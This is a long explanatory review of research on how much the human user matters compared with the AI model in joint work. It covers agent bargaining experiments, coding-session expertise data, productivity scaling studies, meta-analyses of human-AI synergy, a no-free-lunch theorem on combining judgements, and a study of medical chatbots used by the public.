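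Both forecasts need some caution because two models are too few to establish a trend. Scores also can't exceed 100, so a strong model that already scores 80 can gain at most 20 points. This limit explains some of the fall in the first table, but not all of it, since guidance closed 38% of the weak model's gap to a perfect score and only 20% of the strong model's. The limit also applies to sales analysis, where guidance can add at most 15 points if the next model scores 85 without help.

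### Whether removing the user would cost little

The argument's conclusion is about the effect of removing the user's input, but its premises are about shares of ability, text and the variation in results. In both invented tables, the model accounts for most of the variation, yet removing the guidance lowers the strong model's score by 4 points in one and 40 in the other. The conclusion would be safer if a user had the same effect with every model, but in practice the effect of one input often depends on another. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o got one of its worst results, 26%, with the same scaffold, though it reached 38% to 39% with two others.

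The effect of adding a person also depends on the model. *ChatBench* (2025) tested people alone, models alone and the two together on the same questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed its data on 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% right and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%, a gap of 32 points. With a person, the gap was about six points. The interaction is therefore about −26, as with the expense claims, although these people did more than give guidance, since they could answer 55.5% of the questions by themselves.

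In the same data, Riedl and Weidmann separated people's skill at answering alone from their skill at working with the AI. Solo skill was worth about half as much with the AI as without it, but skill at working with the AI was worth slightly more on questions that the model tended to get right. They expect stronger models to make that second skill more valuable, though they tested only two models, both now old. Whether users will matter less may therefore depend on which of their skills is being considered.

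Gowers's experience varies in a similar way. The model first stopped at a weaker bound, which Rajagopal considers a routine modification of his own work. It reached the impressive one after Gowers asked it to go further and then to check some technical statements it had left open. A script could have sent most of those requests. But on other problems Gowers has worked on with language models, they made useful contributions without major new ideas, and he thinks a student working with a model may prove things the model can't prove alone. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some results needed minimal human intervention and others came out of extensive chats.

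Removing people may also do harm that builds up over many tasks. Mario Zechner, who created a framework for building agents, argues that a person can add only so many mistakes to a codebase in a day because people write slowly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says a team of unsupervised agents has no such limit, so small errors pile up before anyone knows they exist. If he is right, a codebase could get worse even if an agent scored as well without a user as with one on every separate task.

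## Experiments that compare a change of user with a change of model

Researchers need to vary both the user and the model on the same work to test whether changing the user matters less than changing the model. Few studies do this cleanly. Most assign the model at random but don't control the skill and instructions people bring, and some vary only the people.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

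In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents traded its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers shaped each agent's standing instructions. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. Once trading began, the agents could not consult the volunteers, and the volunteers could not intervene.

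Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees then exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better results than Haiku. In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The people they traded for barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair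 to both sides.

The owners' negotiating instructions seemed to matter much less. Some had asked for a friendly manner and others for hard bargaining. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining weren't significantly more likely to sell their items, and buyers who wanted it didn't pay significantly less. These sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but the sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic took those prices into account, the instruction had no significant effect.

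This is good evidence that the model mattered, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same items across runs. The evidence that instructions didn't matter is weaker. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but its reported p-value implies a margin of error of about $4 either way. The data would therefore also fit a saving of $3, which is more than buyers saved by having Opus. Owners also told their agents the asking price, so at least that part of the instructions may have affected prices, although people presumably ask more for better things.

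Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), reporting that better models made "not much of a difference". Their participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked and earned a bonus based on their agents' share. The text of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation in results, and participants' measured characteristics for about 17%.

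The experiments disagree partly because their designs differ. In the Camry experiment, everyone had the same car and goal, so little besides the instructions could vary. In Project Deal, the owners listed more than 500 different items, and a short interview with Claude probably evened out differences in how clearly people could brief an agent.

A larger contest also found that bargaining style matters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) collected instructions from 253 people and had the resulting agents play about 120,000 negotiations against one another. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached more deals but took less from each one, while those told to be dominant took more. The contest was large enough to detect effects that Project Deal would have missed. But every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest didn't test whether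 style matters more than the model.

In all three studies, the user was absent once the bargaining began. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when the user stays. They used eight models and seven bargaining games, and a language model played the user, answering the agent's questions and approving the final deal. Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents given the same information in writing. The gain varied by model, from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

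The gain seems to have come from the content of the user's replies. A simulated user who sent only stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" added nothing, and one who gave real answers only at the start added 7.0%. Simulated users are more patient than most people, though, and bring a second model's reasoning to the negotiation, so a human user might add less.

### Expertise in coding sessions

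In about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude.

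Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. It based the rating on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The rating covers the subject of the task, not programming in general. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

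| Outcome of session | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partly successful after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Trouble means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or complaints from the user. Verified success means Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

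Most of the benefit came from having some grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added a little more. The user's occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. That gap stayed about the same over the seven months as both groups improved.

The study can't establish that expertise caused the better results, because people chose their own tasks. An expert may know which jobs an agent can handle and supply tidy files and tests already written, while a novice may ask for something vague or impossible. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. But two repairs that would cost the same on a freelance site can still differ greatly in difficulty.

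Differences in task difficulty could also hide some of the experts' advantage. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the tasks that gave them trouble had about twice the estimated value of those that gave novices trouble. If the experts' tasks were also harder, experts would recover less often than they would on the novices' tasks.

A more basic problem is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence needed to count the session as a verified success, even if the code is no better. A session that happens to go well may make its user look competent.

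*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a controlled study of 59 computer science students, gives some support to the idea that agents make users' skills less important. It found that coding agents masked differences in the students' background skill. The agents helped students write useful code at first, but the students understood the code less well and so found it harder to extend. A study that looks only at a single finished program may therefore underestimate how much the user's knowledge matters over the life of a project.

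### Whether a better model helps once a person has handled the work

The premise about users and models also depends on model improvements reaching the finished work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested whether they do with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The study randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models, or no AI, for tasks from their own profession that took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

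For the analytical and writing tasks, Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, with no apparent increase when they used more powerful models.

People therefore improved the work of the weaker models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made the work of the strongest ones worse. Changing the model made no detectable difference to quality once a person had handled the answer, which counts against the premise. But the results support the sceptic's conclusion that removing the user would do little harm, since with the strongest models it would have raised the grades.

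Better models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress. The pay scheme may have encouraged participants to use better models to finish sooner rather than to improve their work, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7. But the pay scheme can't be the whole explanation, since participants could often have earned the bonus by pasting in a strong model's answer unchanged. They also used a plain chat window with little access to tools, so the result may not apply to today's agents.

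In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found that better models improve some of the work people do with AI. Merali assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the grades of their translations by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so a better model also made the choice of translator matter less.

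### Skill alone and skill with AI

If people can hold back a strong model or rescue a weak one, it matters which people are better at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann used the ChatBench data to separate this skill from the skill of working alone. In that data, people answered three questions alone and then nine more with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

Their statistical model gives each person *i* two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. Each question *j* has a difficulty β, which changes by γ when people have AI help:

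P(correct alone) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

P(correct with AI) = σ(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Two numbers per person, one for ability alone and one for ability with AI, predicted the answers better than a single number did, so working with AI takes more than ordinary problem-solving ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability is easier to estimate. The people who do best alone therefore tend to do well with AI, but they aren't always the best at it.

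AI help reduced the variance in people's ability by 59%, but the remaining differences were large compared with the effect of the model. The variance with AI was 0.58, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76 on the scale of the equations. On a question that the average person with AI gets right 75% of the time, someone one standard deviation above average would be right about 87% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below about 58%. That difference of nearly 30 points is much larger than the roughly six points between people who had GPT-4o and people who had Llama.

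This is the clearest evidence against the premise, despite the old models and multiple-choice questions.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with AI. They had language models score the participants' messages for signs of "theory of mind", which here means considering what the AI knows and can do. People with higher scores did better with AI but not reliably better alone. The AI also gave better replies on questions where a person's messages scored higher than usual for that person, so the pattern isn't only due to some people having more practice with chatbots. These results don't prove that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the better replies, because a clear message could get both a high score and a good reply without any such thought.

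### How users adapt to a new model

Users may also change how they work when the model changes. In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues asked participants to reproduce a picture in ten attempts, using either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer and produced closer copies. The researchers then ran prompts written for each model on both models and used software to measure how closely the images matched the target.

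| Gain in similarity | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The new prompts made no reliable difference on the old model, but on the new one they added about as much as the upgrade had. Jahani and colleagues credit half of the gain to prompting, but that share depends on counting the model change first. Averaged over both orders, prompting accounts for about 30% of the gain and the model for about 70%.

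The same experiment also tried to automate the adaptation by having GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture, and DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58%. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, and it wasn't given the picture that the participant was trying to copy.

These results show that testing a new model with the old prompts can underestimate what the model can do. People at all skill levels adapted by trial and error to a similar extent, so the results don't show how much it matters who the user is.

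### Range restriction

The studies disagree partly because they compare different ranges of users and models. A narrow range makes a factor seem to matter less, which statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose the score on a task is the sum of the user's skill and the model's quality, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each has a variance of 100, so each accounts for half of the variation in scores. Now suppose skill follows a bell curve and a firm hires only people with above-average skill. The variance in skill among them is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the original. The users' share of the variation in scores falls to 36/(36 + 100), or about 26%, although a given improvement in skill still raises the score by as much as before.

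The choice of models can have the same effect. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) had people answer questions with an AI assistant that could search documents. The assistant used a model with 3, 8 or 70 billion weights. People did significantly better with the 8-billion model than with the smallest one, but the 70-billion model gave no significant further improvement. A study that used only the two larger models would have suggested that the model hardly matters.

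Project Deal compared models from the top and bottom of Anthropic's range, but its users all worked for the same AI company. Varying the models more than the users tends to make the choice of model look more important. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* had more than five years of coding experience on average, so the study probably included few novices like those who struggled most in the Claude Code data.

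A firm deciding whether to train its staff or pay for a stronger model should therefore compare the two on its own work. The difference between a novice and an expert is of little use to the firm if all its staff are already competent.

The claim that users matter less than models is most plausible when the users are competent, the models differ greatly in capability, and the agent works alone after a short briefing. Project Deal met these conditions. The small difference between intermediate and expert users of Claude Code also suggests that replacing one competent user with another often changes little. The claim is less plausible when people work with the AI throughout, as in Riedl and Weidmann's data, or rework its answers, as in Merali's 2025 experiment.

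## Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

In Merali's 2025 experiment, professionals improved the weakest models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. This can happen even if people check both equally well, because a more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to damage.

### The condition for improving on the AI

Suppose an AI answers a set of questions and a person may change any of the answers. Let a be the AI's accuracy. The correction rate, r, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person puts right, and the spoiling rate, h, is the share of its right answers that the person makes wrong. A final answer is right if the AI got it right and the person left it right, or if the AI got it wrong and the person corrected it. Joint accuracy is therefore

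J = a(1 − h) + r(1 − a) = a + r(1 − a) − ha.

The person improves on the AI only if the corrections, r(1 − a), outnumber the spoiled answers, ha. Rearranging gives

r/h > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one, and it rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%.

| AI accuracy | r/h must exceed | Spoiling rate at which a person who corrects half the errors adds nothing |
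|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

In the invented invoice trial, the software alone classified 80 of 100 invoices correctly, and the clerk using it got 72 right. If the clerk corrected 6 of the software's 20 errors, they must also have changed 14 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. In that case r is 30% and h is 17.5%, so r is about 1.7 times h. It would have to be more than 4 times h for the clerk using the software to beat the software alone.

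Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person alone, which is the harder test when the person is the better of the two.

How often people overrule an AI is a poor measure of whether they help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. On yes-or-no questions, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33%, if they overrule only right answers, to 100%, if they overrule only wrong ones.

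### How shared errors limit the gain

If the final answer has to be either the person's or the AI's, joint accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one of them gets right. If the AI alone scores 90%, the person alone scores 70%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% of questions, so the pair could reach 97%. If the person instead gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong, the limit is 90%, and the person can't improve on the AI's score, however well they judge which answer to trust.

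*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports the overlap for 89 management research pitches. Two fine-tuned language models judged the pitches together, and 48 experts judged them by majority vote.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The models were right on 56 pitches (63%) and the experts on 37 (42%). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 69 (78%). That is an upper limit calculated afterwards, since nobody had a way of knowing which to believe at the time.

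*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures overlap as the share of cases in which the human and the AI are both wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Both were wrong on 22.5% of the pitches, compared with an expected 21.7%, so their errors were close to independent. That is about as little overlap as one can hope for when people and models judge separately.

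People who see the AI's answer before giving their own may start to share its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the model got right, with no significant gain on the others. If a person improves where the AI is right and gets worse where it is wrong, their average score can stay the same while they become less useful as a check.

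Several theoretical papers from 2026 examine how much a person and an AI can overlap in their errors or information and still do better together than either would alone. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), two parties who are each 80% accurate can gain from combining their answers by confidence only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, and nearly perfect parties need a correlation near zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also accounts for people treating the AI's advice as new evidence when it rests partly on information they have already used. The more the person's and the AI's information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI quality at which the pair beats both members. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models don't naturally meet the conditions necessary for such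 a gain on real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to make different errors from people's had little effect.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

A pair cannot always avoid these problems by following whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule of this kind is always safe. They consider yes-or-no questions for which each party states a probability. Both parties are calibrated, which means that when a party gives an 80% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in 80% of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them.

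Peng and colleagues require only that the rule never be less accurate than the worse of the two parties. They prove that a rule can meet this standard in every situation only if it always follows the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

An invented set of 34 invoices shows how this can happen to a rule that averages.

| Invoices | Truth | Clerk's probability of fraud | Software's probability of fraud | Average |
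|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | Fraudulent | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Fraudulent | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | Honest | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | Fraudulent | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | Fraudulent | 40% | 100% | 70% |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the clerk gives 15 invoices an 80% probability of fraud, and 12 of them are fraudulent. If each party calls an invoice fraudulent when it puts the probability above 50%, the clerk and the software each make five mistakes. Averaging their probabilities produces six, because the average is above 50% for all six honest invoices. Following the more confident party produces the same six mistakes.

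The clerk's 80% is correct for the 15 invoices as a group, but none of the three that the software rates at 40% is fraudulent. The firm can't tell this from either party's confidence. It would have to record how cases turned out when the two gave that combination of figures, and with such a record it could classify all 34 invoices correctly. The proof uses the same idea. For any rule that sometimes contradicts each party, Peng and colleagues construct cases in which the contradiction is a mistake, then mix them until the rule is less accurate than every party.

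The theorem shows only that calibration can't guarantee success when judgements are combined, not that combining them usually fails. Peng and colleagues say that combining can work if the parties' errors are independent, as among jurors whose majority verdict is more reliable than any single vote, or if experience shows when each party tends to be right. They also suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes, an idea they draw from the theorem's exception for certainty. The result is about accuracy on yes-or-no questions and doesn't cover people and AI systems that exchange reasons as well as probabilities.

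### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers yielded 370 comparisons.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every comparison into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative g here means that the pair did worse than what it was compared with.

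| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – when the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%).

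One experiment in the review, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. If the standard deviation were 10 points (an invented figure), the effect size g would be (69 − 55)/10 = 1.4 against people alone and (69 − 73)/10 = −0.4 against the AI alone, the better of the two. With a hundred participants, the correction for sample size would change these values by less than 1%.

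When an AI is right 73% of the time, people reviewing its answers improve on its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than 2.7 times the share of right answers they spoil. Instead, they lowered its accuracy, with four more answers spoiled than corrected for every 100 reviews.

In the same experiment, people identified birds using the same interface and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures, and more if they replaced any of its correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The comparison with hotel reviews fits that explanation but doesn't test it directly, because the two tasks differ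 in other ways too.

They suggest that the results for deciding and creating differ because creative work combines parts that people do better, such as having the idea, with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creating was not, as it rests on only 34 comparisons. The professionals in Merali's study made strong models' writing worse, so a person and an AI together don't reliably beat the better of the two at creative work.

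Experiments that divided the work in advance were rarer still, with only three in the review. In one, physiotherapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the pictures it predicted it would classify better than a person, and passed the rest to the person. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for the person alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited an AI's summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone.

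### Objections to the meta-analysis

Most of the systems in the review are older than today's chatbots. Results seemed to improve with time, from a g of −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, though the 2023 figure was not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible progress, but much slower than progress in AI itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues' newer review, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with their earlier one. In its October 2026 results, human-AI pairs again beat humans alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory and could reflect other differences between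 the experiments.

This largely answers the objection that the losses came from old technology. It doesn't show what happens with the newest models, because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. The figure for synergy comes from only 54 experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. A second agent, from another company's model family, checked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but it agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include.

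Another objection is that laboratory tasks are unlike real work, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that researchers may have studied unrepresentative tasks. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) make a more specific criticism in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies gave that feedback, so most participants had no chance to learn from experience what they and the AI were each good at, which Peng and colleagues consider so useful.

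Berger and colleagues estimate a g of 0.30 when people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, and −0.31 when they got explanations but no feedback. The first estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so feedback may not be enough to produce synergy. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

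According to *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, a referee argued that comparing the pair with the better of the two was too demanding a test, because one often performs much better than the other on average, which leaves the pair little room to improve. In the referee's view, people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare failures, which have little effect on an average. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by giving more prominence to the comparison with humans alone and recommending measures that account for how serious different errors are. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people do catch the rare failures, since most of the experiments measured only overall performance.

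The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because whichever of the person or the AI scored higher in an experiment will sometimes have done so by luck, especially when their scores are close. This bias can't explain much of the loss in cases like the hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 points ahead.

Publication bias is less of a worry for the main finding. Journals would probably favour experiments in which people and AI work well together, which would make the average too high. Statistical tests showed no clear sign of bias in the comparison with the better of the two. In both reviews, however, smaller experiments showed larger gains over humans alone, so those gains may be overstated.

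Thomas Malone, one of the reviewers, doesn't think firms should give up on combining people and AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, he says the two work best together when each does what it does better than the other.

### Conversation and one-way advice

Some human-AI pairs beat the AI alone even when the AI is the stronger partner. In the ChatBench data, GPT-4o alone did better than people alone, but Riedl and Weidmann report that the two together did better still. People also improved on their own scores on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

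Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The pairs still beat the better party on average, because people gained when the AI was right, but their gain was only 21% to 38% of what perfect choices between the person's answer and the AI's would have achieved. On the logical reasoning questions, the pairs' advantage did not hold up once the analysis allowed for which questions were chosen.

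Being able to question the AI may explain the difference, since people can ask for its reasoning and notice where it fails. But the two experiments also used different tasks, systems and participants, so they don't isolate the effect of conversation.

### An experiment in which people improved the result

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop, with products and sales figures taken from the clothing chain H&M. In each period, a player chose how much to order before knowing the demand, earned a margin on every item sold and paid to store what was left. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with nothing left over.

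Players had help from a standard ordering formula, either alone or with a language model that could depart from the formula and explained its reasons. Each player tried three arrangements, in random order across three products. Baek and colleagues also ran the automated methods without people.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advises, person decides | 0.466 |
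| Formula advises, model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula and model advise, person decides | 0.534 |
| Model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

A person at the last step made a statistically significant improvement on both automated methods. Baek and colleagues report that the pair outperformed the better of the person and the model by about 10%. Their "human alone" condition included the formula's advice, so this result shows what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have a conventional tool.

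Players working with a model could score higher on average than either players alone or the model alone, even if no individual beat the better of their own score and the model's. This would happen if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues checked for this by comparing the distribution of scores in different groups. Suppose 70% of people would score no more than 0.5 using the better of their own judgement and the model's, but only 40% score that low when they work with the model. At least 30% of people must then have gained from working with it. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players did better with the model than either would have done alone, depending on the product. The average gain for individuals was clear for only one of the three products.

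Several features of the game may explain why its result differed from those of most experiments in the reviews. People and the model performed similarly, scoring 0.466 and 0.482 respectively when given the formula. Players saw the actual demand after every order, a kind of feedback that most earlier experiments lacked. They also chose a quantity, so they could raise or lower the model's suggestion by any amount, whereas someone choosing between two answers can only accept or reject the AI's.

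The most direct evidence comes from the changes players made. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and so recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes failed to detect this, and players ordered more than it suggested. For a blazer, players ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model used the same kind of reasoning but made partly different mistakes, which is the condition the theoretical papers identify.

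The person's role in the process also mattered. When players could only guide the model every four periods, the two together scored slightly below the model alone. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could change this. Their wider tests used relatively light models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a model that noticed every missing order would have left players less to correct.

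## When going through a user lowers the AI's accuracy

In the hotel-review experiment, the software read every review itself, so its accuracy didn't depend on the person using it. A chatbot usually works only from what its user types. If the user describes a problem badly, the AI's accuracy can fall before anyone accepts or rejects its advice.

Loss through conversation is the difference between how often a model is right when it reads a full written case and how often people reach the right answer by discussing the same case with it. This is A − J, the AI's score alone minus the joint score. If C is the share of conversations in which the model's replies include the right answer, the loss splits into two parts:

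A − J = (A − C) + (C − J).

The first bracket is the accuracy lost before the model answers. This can happen because the user leaves out facts, or because the model guesses before it has them all and then sticks with its guess. The second bracket is the accuracy lost between the model's answer and the user's, for example when the user picks the wrong suggestion from a list that contains the right one.

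Ruth, an invented patient, flew home from Singapore on Friday. By Monday her left calf is sore and swollen, and she gets out of breath on the stairs. A doctor who read these facts together would worry that a blood clot had travelled from her leg to her lungs, which is an emergency. A good model given all of them would probably worry too.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) measured this loss with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally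 use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

| Stage | Answers with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario (A) | 94.9% |
| Model's replies in conversation (C) | about 69% |
| User's final answer (J) | under 34.5% |

Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more afterwards. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one, so the models provided no augmentation on this measure.

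Accuracy fell less for the choice of what to do, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The scoring may exaggerate how much accuracy fell in naming conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe them well.

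### Facts the user leaves out

Ruth tells an AI that her calf has been sore since the weekend and asks which stretches would help. She doesn't mention her flight or her breathlessness, because she doesn't connect them with her leg.

Omissions like hers were common in Oxford. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. In two other conversations, users described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but much of the difference may be because only the second user said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed.

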